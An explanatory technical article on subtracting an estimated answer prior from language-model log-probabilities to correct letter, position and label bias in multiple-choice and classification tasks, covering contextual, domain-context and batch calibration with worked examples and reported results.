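# Subtracting an estimated answer prior from a model's log-probabilities: methods, and why bias can remain

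## What an answer prior is and what subtracting it does

Prior subtraction is a way to correct a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions without retraining the model. These questions include tests of what a model knows, picking the better of two texts, and classification tasks such as labelling a review "positive" or "negative". A model may favour one letter, position or label regardless of the question's content. The answer prior is the part of the model's preference that does not come from that content, written as a probability distribution over the options. Prior subtraction estimates this distribution and subtracts its logarithm from the logarithm of the model's predicted probabilities. The same arithmetic works for vision-language models, which take images or video along with text.

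### Probabilities, logarithms and log-odds

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters such as "A". For any prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Logits can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

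To test a model on a multiple-choice question, an evaluator writes a prompt containing the question, the options labeled A to D, and "Answer:" at the end, then reads the model's probabilities for the four letter tokens. The most probable letter counts as the model's answer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that this is the default scoring for MMLU, a widely used benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects, and for the standard evaluation software. The four probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, are the observed prediction, which is the model's probability distribution over the answer options for the unaltered input.

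The natural logarithm of a number is the power to which e must be raised to give that number. The logarithm of 1 is 0, of 0.5 about −0.69, and of 0.1 about −2.30, so smaller probabilities have more negative logarithms. Because log(a/b) = log a − log b, subtracting the log of the prior from a log-probability is equivalent to dividing the probability by the prior.

The log-odds between two options is the difference between their log-probabilities. If A has probability 0.40 and B has 0.32, the log-odds in favour of A is log(0.40/0.32), or 0.22. Zero means a tie, and 0.69 means that A is twice as probable as B. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, note that the log-odds also equals the difference between the two logits, because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels. The log-odds between A and B therefore does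 not depend on how much probability the model gives to C, D or tokens that are not options.

### Moving the correct answers

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether models favor particular answer letters by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter, trying each letter in turn. The questions and option texts stayed the same, so a model that chose by content alone would keep its score. Meta's llama-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% with all correct answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D.

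A program that always answered "A" would get 100% on the version of the test with every correct answer at A, so the high score there is no sign of knowledge. The informative measure is the placement range, the gap between a model's scores at the best and worst placements, which is 27.0 points for llama-30B. A gap that size can reverse a comparison between models. In the original order, gpt-3.5-turbo led llama-30B by 67.2% to 53.1%, but with the correct answers at A, llama-30B led by 68.2% to 65.3%.

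Not all models favour A. An instruction-tuned version of falcon-40B scored 38.3% when the correct answers were at A and 69.1% when they were at D, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored highest when they were at C. In a separate check, Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 questions with 250 correct answers per letter. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8% on these questions.

These models are from 2023, and newer ones do better. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on MMLU with a direct answer and no example questions in the prompt. The placement range was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Putting five worked examples before each question raised Qwen3-1.7B's range to 56.9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered the range to 5.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and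 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but did not change it for GPT-5.2. With the same reasoning prompt in Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a range of 20.8 points. So size and reasoning help a good deal in English, but they don't guarantee a small range in other languages. The small models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* picked the letter shown first about 95% of the time, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

### A preference for the letter or for the place

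Selection bias is Zheng and colleagues' term for a model's tendency to choose certain option letters or positions regardless of what the options say. It could come from token bias, which is a preference for the symbol itself. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example that the token "A" may be more frequent in English than "D". It could also come from position bias, a preference for a place in the list, such as favoring the last option because the model read it most recently.

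In the ordinary layout, D always labels the last option, so a preference for the letter D and a preference for the last position predict the same answers. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system with this problem. Its accuracy of 84% looked unremarkable, but over 50 questions it chose A and B eight times each, C 12 times and D 22 times. We can't tell from those counts whether it favored the letter or the position. Moving the correct answers around doesn't resolve this, because D still labels the last option. The correct answers were moved this way in the pedagogical benchmark, where some models avoided D, but the results couldn't establish whether they were avoiding the letter or the position.

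To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues changed the letters instead. For each answer letter, they calculated recall, the share of questions answered correctly when that letter is correct. The recall spread is the standard deviation of these shares across letters. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. They then shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C and a letter no longer marked a position. The spread barely changed, falling to 5.1. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the chosen option, it fell to 1.0. For this model, the letter token accounted for most of the bias.

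They draw the same conclusion for their 20 models as a whole. It holds as a general tendency, but less reliably for individual models. When the letters were removed, llama-30B and falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias, and llama-2-70B's bias on MMLU rose slightly, perhaps because token bias and position bias had been cancelling each other out.

The prompt can also bias a model's answers. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) introduces NonsenseQA, a test of 1,000 questions made of random words, with random words as options and a randomly chosen "correct" answer. A model should score about 25% because the questions have no real answers. But the prompt also contained five example questions, and in the runs that moved the correct answer, the examples' answers were at the same letter as the test question's. None of the 13 models averaged below 40% in these runs, and some had median scores above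 95%. Replacing the letters with identical dashes and asking for the full answer text lowered the medians. An answer prior therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so an estimate made with one set of examples may not fit another.

### Taking the prior out

Prior subtraction does not need to know whether the letter or the place is responsible. As long as each letter keeps its place in the list, one distribution over the letters covers both. The method rests on a simple model of how the observed prediction comes about:

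observed prediction ∝ answer prior × content-based belief

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a common factor", which here makes the probabilities add up to 1. The content-based belief is the distribution the model would give if only the contents of the options counted. Zheng and colleagues assume that the two factors in the product act independently of each other, that reordering the options does not change the belief about any option's content, and that the prior may vary with the question but not with the order of its options. These assumptions need not hold for every neural network. Nobody can observe the two factors separately inside the model, and the formula is useful to the extent that corrections built on it work.

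With logarithms the product becomes a sum, and the prior moves to the other side:

log debiased = log observed − log prior + constant

The constant is the same for every option, so it cannot affect which one scores highest. Renormalising (rescaling the results to add up to 1) removes it.

Suppose a model's observed prediction over A, B, C and D is (0.40, 0.32, 0.16, 0.12), and its estimated answer prior is (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20).

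| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed prediction | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Answer prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Observed ÷ prior | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Log observed − log prior | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.22 | −0.51 |
| After renormalising | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The correction changes the answer from A to B. As the third row shows, A received exactly the probability it would have had with no evidence, while the question's content raised B to 1.6 times its prior probability. If the content had been uninformative, the observed prediction would have equalled the prior, every ratio would have been 1, and the corrected prediction would have been 0.25 for each option. A uniform prior changes nothing because it divides every option's probability by the same number.

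In practice, the prior has to be estimated. Zheng and colleagues estimate it by reordering the options in a small sample of questions. They average the results into a single distribution, the global prior, and apply it to all remaining questions.

### The Bayesian reading

The word "prior" comes from Bayes' rule, and the rule gives a second justification for the subtraction. Write x for the input and y for a label. Bayes' rule says

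p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input, p(x | y) says how typical the input is for that label, and p(y) is the label's overall frequency according to the model. Now suppose that labels occur with other frequencies, q(y), where the model is in use, while inputs with a given label look the same as before. The probabilities that fit the new situation are

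q(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) · q(y) ∝ p(y | x) · q(y) / p(y)

So the user divides by the old label frequency and multiplies by the new one, q(y). If the new frequencies are all equal, q(y) cancels, leaving only the division by the old frequency, which is prior subtraction when written in logs. The result is the posterior, the probability of each label after seeing the input, under equal label frequencies.

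Statisticians knew this formula long before language models. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker called it well known in 2002, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Their motivating case is medical diagnosis, where researchers often train a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people although the disease is far rarer in the population. Suppose 10% of the population has the disease, and the classifier gives a patient a 0.80 probability of having it. Weighting 0.80 by 0.1/0.5 and 0.20 by 0.9/0.5 gives 0.16 and 0.36. After renormalising, the patient's probability of disease is 0.31, so the more likely diagnosis changes from sick to healthy.

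They also tested the correction on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on two equally frequent classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test cases, correcting with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. Accuracy stayed at 87.0% when the classes were equally frequent in the test data too.

Image recognition has a similar problem, since some classes have far more photographs than others. In *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) subtract the log of each class's training frequency from its logit. They show that, given accurate probabilities, this minimises the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. Dividing the logits by the frequency instead can rank the classes differently, and can prevent a rare class with a negative logit from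 being chosen.

A language model has no obvious frequency table that gives its answer prior. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that even for an image classifier, subtracting the class counts can be wrong because the prior the model has effectively learned may differ from them. It estimates the prior from the model's predictions instead. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the letter preferences of language models of different sizes from one family, though the models had learned from the same data, which also suggests that a learned prior may not simply follow the training data.

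The derivation assumes that only the label frequencies are wrong and that p(x | y) is accurate. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) tested this with GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative from four examples in the prompt. When the reviews are ranked by the model's odds for "positive", a random positive review ranks above a random negative one more than 95% of the time on average. Yet the model's F1 score, which measures the quality of its actual classifications, barely reached 0.8. The model ordered the reviews almost correctly but put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place, which is the kind of error that subtraction corrects. The result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy task with two labels.

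The correction also assumes that each answer is correct equally often, as *Generative Calibration* notes earlier methods generally did. This is usually harmless for answer letters, because test writers can shuffle the options. It may be badly wrong for labels such as "positive", and a user who knows the true frequencies should multiply the corrected probabilities by them and rescale the results to sum to 1. In the worked example, if A were correct in only 10% of questions and each other letter in 30%, the corrected prediction would become (0.10, 0.48, 0.24, 0.18).

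A version from fairness research lets the prior differ between groups of inputs. Zhang, Lu and Sang (2024), in *Inference-Time Rule Eraser*, prove that subtracting the log prior from the model's log-probabilities and then applying softmax gives exactly the prediction of a fair model, on the same condition that inputs with a given label are alike in both settings. Their prior depends on an attribute such as gender, so a photograph of a woman can receive a different correction from a photograph of a man.

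*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) also arrives at this formula, but for answer texts. Scoring each option by the probability of its wording unfairly penalizes rare wordings. For a question about where a person could submerge himself in water, "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but a model assigns most of its probability to more common phrases such as "bathtub". The paper instead scores options by pointwise mutual information, log P(y | x) − log P(y), which measures how much more probable the question x makes the answer y. It estimates P(y) from a short piece of text without the question. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 61.0% to 66.7%, but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, from 57.6% to 53.5%. The correction for selection bias makes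 the same subtraction, but removes the probability of a letter or position rather than that of a phrase.

### The margin rule

It is easy to work out which answers a subtraction can change. Option i beats option j after the correction if

log observed(i) − log prior(i) > log observed(j) − log prior(j)

and moving the terms around gives

log observed(j) − log observed(i) < log prior(j) − log prior(i)

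The left side is j's observed log-odds lead over i, and the right side is the prior's log-odds in favour of j over i. Subtracting the prior moves i ahead of j only if the left side is smaller than the right. In the worked example, A led B by 0.22 and the prior favoured A by log(0.40/0.20), or 0.69, so B led A by 0.47 after the subtraction.

On a second question with the same prior, the observed prediction is (0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05). A's log-probability is 1.54 higher than B's, more than twice its head start from the prior, so A remains the answer after subtraction, with a corrected probability of 0.54. With this prior, A remains the answer whenever its observed probability is more than twice that of every other option.

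With two labels, subtracting the prior moves the decision threshold. An uncorrected model classifies a review as positive if the odds for "positive" exceed 1. After the correction, the odds must exceed p(positive)/p(negative), the ratio of the estimated priors. *Generative Calibration* illustrates its method with a prompt whose two examples are both positive. The estimated prior for that prompt is 0.96 for positive and 0.04 for negative, so the odds would have to exceed 24 to 1.

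A global prior is the same for every question, so subtracting it shifts the log-odds between any two letters by a fixed amount across the whole test. An answer changes only when the shift is large enough to overcome the model's preference for it. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the model usually had low confidence in the answers that the correction changed, and the new answer was typically already among its top two. The shift is the same whether the original answer is right or wrong, so if A had been correct in the worked example, the subtraction would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy improves when more answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong, as happened in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

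Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logit Adjustment*, study the same rule for any fixed offset. They prove that a fixed offset recovers the best possible ranking if the needed correction between two labels is the same for every input. Their counterexample is an image classifier trained on many cats and few leopards. It assigns cat and leopard probabilities of 56% and 44% for a clear photograph of a leopard, 70% and 30% for a distant, partly hidden leopard, and 67% and 33% for a cat. In log-odds, cat leads by 0.24, 0.85 and 0.71. Correcting the second leopard requires an offset above 0.85, which also makes the classifier label the cat a leopard.

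Even where a single offset fits, subtracting it may not restore accuracy. Guo and Yuan examined 45 conditions in which models gave nearly the same label to every input. Subtracting the batch's average log-odds rebalanced the two labels in all 45 conditions but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the log-odds held no information about the individual inputs after the subtraction, so correcting them could not restore accuracy.

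### Removing part of the prior

A user who does not fully trust the estimated prior can remove only some of it. The correction strength, written α, is the exponent on the prior:

debiased ∝ observed / prior^α, or log debiased = log observed − α · log prior + constant

At α = 0 the prediction is unchanged, and at α = 1 the whole estimated prior is subtracted. In the margin rule, α multiplies the head start, so the answer in the worked example changes from A to B once α · 0.69 exceeds 0.22, at about α = 0.32. At α = 0.5 the result is (0.32, 0.36, 0.18, 0.14), with B narrowly ahead of A. α can also exceed 1, which subtracts more than the estimated prior. At α = 2 the result is (0.14, 0.46, 0.23, 0.17), and A has the lowest probability even though it ranks second on content alone.

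Menon and colleagues use the same multiplier, which they call τ, and give a reason to set it to a value other than 1. Neural networks often output probabilities that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Subtracting τ times the log prior from the logits ranks the labels exactly as dividing the logits by τ and then subtracting the log prior would. Tuning τ therefore corrects the scale of the probabilities and removes the prior in one step. Their prior is a table of frequencies from outside the model. A prior estimated from the model's own outputs is likely to have the same distortion, so their argument applies only partly to answer letters.

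### Two meanings of "calibration"

Many papers on prior subtraction call it calibration, but that word has an older, different meaning. In the older sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. The standard tool for this is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number. As Wang and colleagues note, it keeps the ranking of the options. In the worked example, a temperature of 2 flattens the observed prediction to about (0.33, 0.29, 0.21, 0.18), and the answer is still A. Temperature scaling therefore cannot change a model's answer, which is the purpose of prior subtraction.

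The two are related, however, because Bayes' rule justifies dividing by the prior only if the model's outputs are real probabilities under the old label frequencies. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) concludes that, for image classifiers, logit adjustment needs well-calibrated confidence to give unbiased predictions. Under the margin rule, if a model overstates the lead of its top answer, subtracting an accurate prior will fail to overturn some answers that it should.

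## Estimating the prior from blank inputs

The most direct way to see which answers a model favours regardless of content is to give it an input without any. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) based a method called contextual calibration on this idea in *Calibrate Before Use*. They wanted to explain why GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, gave unstable results when it learned a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. With a 2.7-billion-parameter version and four labelled film reviews as examples, reordering the examples could move accuracy on new reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%.

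They traced the instability to GPT-3's preferences for labels that were frequent among the examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and label words that are common in ordinary text. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On DBPedia, a test of sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Together, these preferences usually caused a simple shift in the label probabilities. For one prompt, raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 was enough to reach 94% accuracy.

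### Contextual calibration step by step

Take a prompt with two examples, "Subpar acting." labelled negative and "Beautiful film." labelled positive, followed by a new review. Contextual calibration has four steps:

1. Replace the new review with a placeholder such as "N/A" and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
2. Read the probabilities of the label words and rescale them to sum to 1. With "N/A" in this prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, where an unbiased model would give 50%.
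3. Do the same with other placeholders and average the results. Zhao and colleagues used "N/A", an empty string, and the word MASK in square brackets.
4. For each real review, divide the observed prediction by this average and choose the label with the highest result.

As a formula, with x for the input and C for the examples and wording around it:

debiased(y) ∝ P(y | x, C) / average of P(y | placeholder, C)

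If the average in the example were also 61.8%, a review would count as positive only when the model gave "Positive" a probability above 61.8%. The estimate needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt, and it takes three extra model runs per prompt, regardless of the number of reviews.

The correction raised accuracy substantially in the original tests. With no examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 went from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews, a test of sorting news articles into four topics, and from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. With eight examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version went from 54.0% to 82.0% on film reviews. With no examples, the corrected smaller model beat the uncorrected larger one on AGNews by 19.3 points. The correction had little room to help where accuracy was already high, and the larger model's score on film reviews with eight examples fell from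 95.6% to 95.3%.

### The choice of placeholder

If a placeholder were free of content, it would not matter which one the user picked. Zhao and colleagues compared several placeholders on film reviews, with one example in the prompt, and on news, with none.

| Placeholder | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| Random letters | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| Average of "N/A", MASK and the empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |
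| Random letters and digits | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| MASK in square brackets | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |

Every placeholder beat the uncorrected model, but the best and worst are 10.3 points apart on reviews and 8.2 on news. A placeholder that works well on one task can do poorly on another, as "abc" did. Averaging three placeholders did better than using any one of them alone, which suggests that their individual errors partly cancel out. But Zhao and colleagues chose this combination because it did best on the news test, so the 66.5% is somewhat inflated.

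In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) used "N/A" to correct GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three sets of reviews. The corrected predictions leaned towards "positive". Dividing by the estimated prior pushes predictions away from the answers it favours, so "N/A" must have drawn too much probability to "negative", possibly because it means that something is missing. A longer string of "N/A" made the lean worse, but the same number of random English words did not produce it.

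The length of the placeholder also matters. Fei and colleagues compared the longest and shortest tenth of the texts from 24 datasets and found that long strings of random words worked better for the long texts, and short strings for the short ones.

### Blanks taken from the task

"N/A" looks nothing like a film review or an exam question, so a model may respond to it differently than to any real input. Two methods address this by constructing the blank input from the task itself.

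The first comes from Holtzman and colleagues, whose method subtracts the log-probability of an answer's wording. They needed that probability without the question, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave erratic estimates when the answer had no context at all. Neither model had learned to predict an excerpt from nothing, and many answers are very rare as texts. So they kept a short piece of the prompt, usually its ending, which they call the domain premise. For the prompt "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM", the domain premise is "because". The score is

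score(y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | domain premise)

and its name is domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more probable "it was 3 AM" becomes as a reason for the bar closing than as a reason for anything at all.

This score came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 86.7% of the test sets, depending on model size. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. Holtzman and colleagues could compare it with contextual calibration on five tests, and it did better on all five with the 2.7-billion-parameter model and on four with the largest.

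The subtraction assumes that how common a phrase is has no bearing on whether it is correct. That assumption fails on ARC Easy, another set of school science questions, where the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the correct answers there are stock phrases, so their high probability was a useful clue that the subtraction removed.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple test for whether synonyms outside the list of options could have kept an option from ranking first. Suppose the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, and all texts outside the list share 0.15. Even if all of those texts were synonyms of the second option, its total would be only 0.45. Competition between wordings therefore can't explain why the model chose the first option, but subtracting the estimated prior may still change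 the choice.

The second method, domain-context calibration, comes from Fei and colleagues. They tested GPT-J on a hate-speech task, labelling tweets "neutral" or "hate". When they replaced the tweet with random English words, the model showed no preference for either label. When they used random words from the dataset's tweets instead, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the jumbled words expressed nothing hateful. The task's vocabulary alone biased the model towards one label, and no general-purpose placeholder could have revealed that.

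Their estimate therefore uses random words from the task's own unlabelled texts, with as many words in each jumble as the average input has:

prior(y) = (1/M) · [P(y | jumble 1, C) + … + P(y | jumble M, C)]

They used M = 20 jumbles and found that 50 unlabelled texts supply enough words for a stable estimate. The rest of the procedure is the same as in contextual calibration.

On the hate-speech test, GPT-J's macro-F1 (the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each label) was 32.8 without correction, 36.4 with contextual calibration and 61.2 with domain-context calibration. Across all 24 datasets, the scores averaged 48.9, 50.1 and 59.1. Most of the improvement came from changing which words were used as the blank input.

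Renaming the labels from "neutral" and "hate" to "X" and "Y" also avoided this bias, because the vocabulary of the tweets no longer favoured either label. But the meaningful names gave the best score once domain-context calibration had removed the bias, presumably because the model can also use them to identify the task.

Estimating the prior from domain words has its own risk, because the estimate may partly reflect how common each label really is. A prior of 0.95 would do so if most tweets in a collection were hateful, but the two labels are nearly balanced in this dataset.

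### Blanks that understate the bias

All of these methods assume that the model's answer prior is the same for a blank input as for real text. Guo and Yuan tested this in 2026 on five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using 20 pairs of label words, such as "circle" and "square", and eight examples in each prompt. They scored 86 conditions, including the 45 mentioned earlier in which the model gave nearly the same label to every input.

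Contextual calibration restored a reasonable balance in only 16 of the 45 unbalanced conditions, and it disrupted the balance in 2 of the other 41. Domain-context calibration also restored balance in 16. A variant of Holtzman and colleagues' score, which used the same input without the examples as its reference, restored balance in 4 and disrupted it in 5. That reference cannot capture bias caused by the examples, and because it still contains the input, subtracting it can also remove evidence that the input provides.

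The bias estimated from blank inputs was in the right direction but often too small. Suppose a model favours "circle" over "square" by an average of 4.0 in log-odds on real texts, but by only 2.0 on blanks. Subtracting the blank estimate leaves an average lead of 2.0, so the model still answers "circle" for most inputs. Guo and Yuan call the ratio of the blank estimate to the real-text average the prior share, which is 0.5 here. Among the 38 most severe conditions, contextual calibration repaired none of the 18 with a prior share below 0.55, but it repaired four of the five with a share of 0.8 or more.

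The share of the bias that blank inputs capture can also change as the prompt grows. For one model labelling reviews "positive" or "negative", the correction worked with up to 16 examples but had stopped working by 24. Adding examples shifted the model's answers on real inputs further towards "positive", but the estimate from blank inputs shifted less. A reference built from a batch of real inputs avoids this gap because it includes the bias that real text adds.

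### When the correction lowers accuracy

An estimate that is too small leaves some bias behind, but a wrong one can do more damage than the original bias. In Fei and colleagues' results, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score on 12 of the 24 datasets. On three tweet-classification tasks with no examples in the prompt, it cut the average macro-F1 from 56.0 to 30.9, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9. Contextual calibration also lowered the average for an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 from 64.1 to 56.7 on the same three tasks, with eight examples and written instructions. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) reports smaller drops with the open model BLOOM. With four examples, contextual calibration raised the average score across the paper's tasks from 71.7 to 75.9 but lowered the score on one task from 72.2 to 70.4.

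Contextual calibration fails most clearly when the answers are letters. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with two examples in the prompt. Accuracy rose on questions with fixed answer words, from 59.0% to 70.8% on bAbI (reading-comprehension questions turned into yes/no form) and from 49.0% to 60.7% on SNLI (which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). On MMLU's four-option questions, accuracy fell by between 9.5 and 14.0 points in all four subject groups.

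Bhatt and Ivanova tracked bias separately from accuracy, as *Beyond Performance* (2024) had done for contextual and domain-context calibration. They measured bias as the share of answers that would have to move to another letter to match the distribution of correct answers. On the social science questions, this share rose from 0.038 before the correction to 0.386 after it. The model had used the letters almost evenly on real questions and showed a strong preference only on blank inputs, so dividing by that preference created a new bias. The instruction-tuned version of the model was much less sensitive and lost between 0.3 and 1.7 points.

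If each letter is correct about equally often, a user can detect this kind of failure without knowing the right answers. When the model chooses letters less evenly after the correction than before, the estimated prior is wrong. It also makes sense to check how evenly the model chooses letters before applying a global correction, since a model that already chooses them evenly has little to gain from one.

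### Blank and single-frame references for video

Researchers still used blank inputs in 2026, sometimes only to diagnose a problem. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for finding the causes of faults in computer systems, applies contextual calibration to check whether known label biases explain a model's extremely lopsided predictions.

*Zero-MELO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses blank inputs to improve the predictions themselves. The task is to recognise micro-gestures, small and brief movements such as pressing the lips together or touching an ear, in short video clips. The main model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that had no training on the task. Each possible gesture is scored by the average negative log-probability of the tokens in its label, and the gesture with the lowest score is the prediction.

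Without correction, these scores were almost useless. On iMiGUE, a dataset of such clips, the model gave 89.9% of the clips the same label, which was about adjusting a button, collar or tie. Two other vision-language models favoured the same label, one of them for 99.7% of clips.

Wang, Yang and colleagues score every label again under two altered videos. The blank reference hides the video completely, so it shows which labels the model prefers from the text alone. The low-rank reference repeats one frame for the length of the clip, which keeps the person's appearance and removes the movement. (A stack of identical frames, written as a matrix, has rank 1.) Each correction is a subtraction:

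corrected score(y) = score(y | video) − score(y | reference)

This is prior subtraction with the signs reversed and the log-probabilities averaged over the label's tokens. A soft minimum then combines the two corrected scores, so a label can rank highly if it scores well under either correction.

With the blank reference alone, the share of the most common prediction fell from 89.9% to 38.6%, and the number of different gestures the model predicted rose from 6 to 23. Predictions were still concentrated on one label, which was now "crossing fingers". Mean-class accuracy, which averages accuracy across gestures so that rare ones count equally, rose from 5.2% to 13.6%.

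A second experiment, with a slightly different prompt and input format, compared the references. Mean-class accuracy was 3.6% without correction, 14.6% with the single-frame reference, 20.4% with the blank reference and 23.6% with both. The full system also searches each clip for useful close-ups, which raised accuracy to 26.8%. Asking the same model directly to name the gesture gave 16.2%.

The two references correct mostly different mistakes. Of the clips that the uncorrected model got wrong, 6.1% were fixed only by the blank, 5.9% only by the single frame, and 2.3% by either one. The blank fixed 85.1% of the errors on "crossing fingers", and the single frame fixed 72.0% of those on "rubbing eyes".

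The scores help explain why the blank fixed some clips and the still frame fixed others. In the clips that only the blank fixed, the blank reference favoured the wrong label over the right one by 1.21 on average, and the still frame added nothing to that gap. In the clips that only the still frame fixed, it added 0.92. So part of the model's preference comes from the wording of the labels and part from how the person looks in a still frame, and a text-only blank cannot measure the second part. Later methods extend this approach by removing one part of a multimodal question at a time.

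Neither reference fixed the remaining 85.8% of the errors. Many of those clips need visual detail that the model missed, so the full system adds close-ups. Searching for these close-ups takes most of the computation. On one A100 graphics processor, the full system takes about 400 seconds and 585 model calls per clip. Calibration accounts for under 10 seconds and 75 calls of that total.

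## Estimating the prior from a batch of predictions

Blank inputs can miss bias that appears only on real text, so batch calibration estimates the prior from the model's predictions for real, unlabelled inputs. Zhou, Wan and colleagues proposed it in *Batch Calibration* (2023) after finding that blank inputs gave misleading estimates on some tasks. One was QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, and Google's PaLM 2 model leans towards "entailment", the label for a sentence that answers the question. Random words also gave a skewed estimate on this task.

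### How batch calibration works

The user runs the model on M inputs, averages the observed predictions, and divides each prediction by the average:

prior(y) = (1/M) · [P(y | input 1, C) + … + P(y | input M, C)]

debiased(y) ∝ P(y | x, C) / prior(y)

Suppose a model gives four film reviews "positive" probabilities of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The average is 0.75, so the estimated prior is 0.75 for "positive" and 0.25 for "negative".

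| Probability of "positive" | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Review 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Corrected | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The uncorrected model calls all four reviews positive. After the correction, the last two become negative.

Batch calibration needs no extra model runs, since the user already has the predictions. The user can wait until every input has been scored, or correct answers along the way with a running estimate. After n mini-batches, the next one updates the prior like this:

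new prior = n/(n+1) · old prior + 1/(n+1) · average of the new mini-batch

The estimate becomes more stable as more inputs arrive. Early inputs get a rougher correction, so the same review can receive different labels depending on when it arrives.

With one example in the prompt, batch calibration had the best average score across 13 classification tasks, for both a small and a large version of PaLM 2. The comparison included contextual and domain-context calibration. Zhou and colleagues also applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their version that learns one extra parameter from some labelled data improves the results slightly.

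### Averaging probabilities or their logarithms

Zhou and colleagues treat dividing by the average probability and subtracting the average log-probability as the same operation. The two differ, but they usually give similar results. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average log-probability, as do Guo and Yuan.

The logarithmic version fits the product formula (observed prediction ∝ answer prior × content-based belief) better. Consider two equally common labels with answer priors of 0.80 and 0.20, and a model that would give the right label a probability of 0.90 on content alone. The formula gives the first label an observed probability of 0.97 when it is right and 0.31 when it is wrong. These average 0.64, well below the true prior of 0.80. The log-odds are 3.58 and −0.81, and they average 1.39, exactly the log-odds of the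 prior, because the evidence for the two labels cancels out.

However, one very confident prediction can change the logarithmic average a lot. If the first review in the table had a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.90, the average probability would rise only from 0.75 to 0.77, but the threshold from averaging log-odds would rise from 0.77 to 0.92. The second review would then also be classified as negative.

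### Several methods, one score

Guo and Yuan show that when there are two labels, the blank-input and batch methods all compare the same log-odds score with a threshold. They differ only in where they set the threshold.

| Method | Predict the first label if its log-odds exceed |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0 |
| Contextual calibration | the log-odds on blank inputs |
| Domain-context calibration | the log-odds on random words from the task |
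| Variant of Holtzman and colleagues' score | the log-odds for the same input without examples |
| Batch calibration | the average log-odds over the batch |

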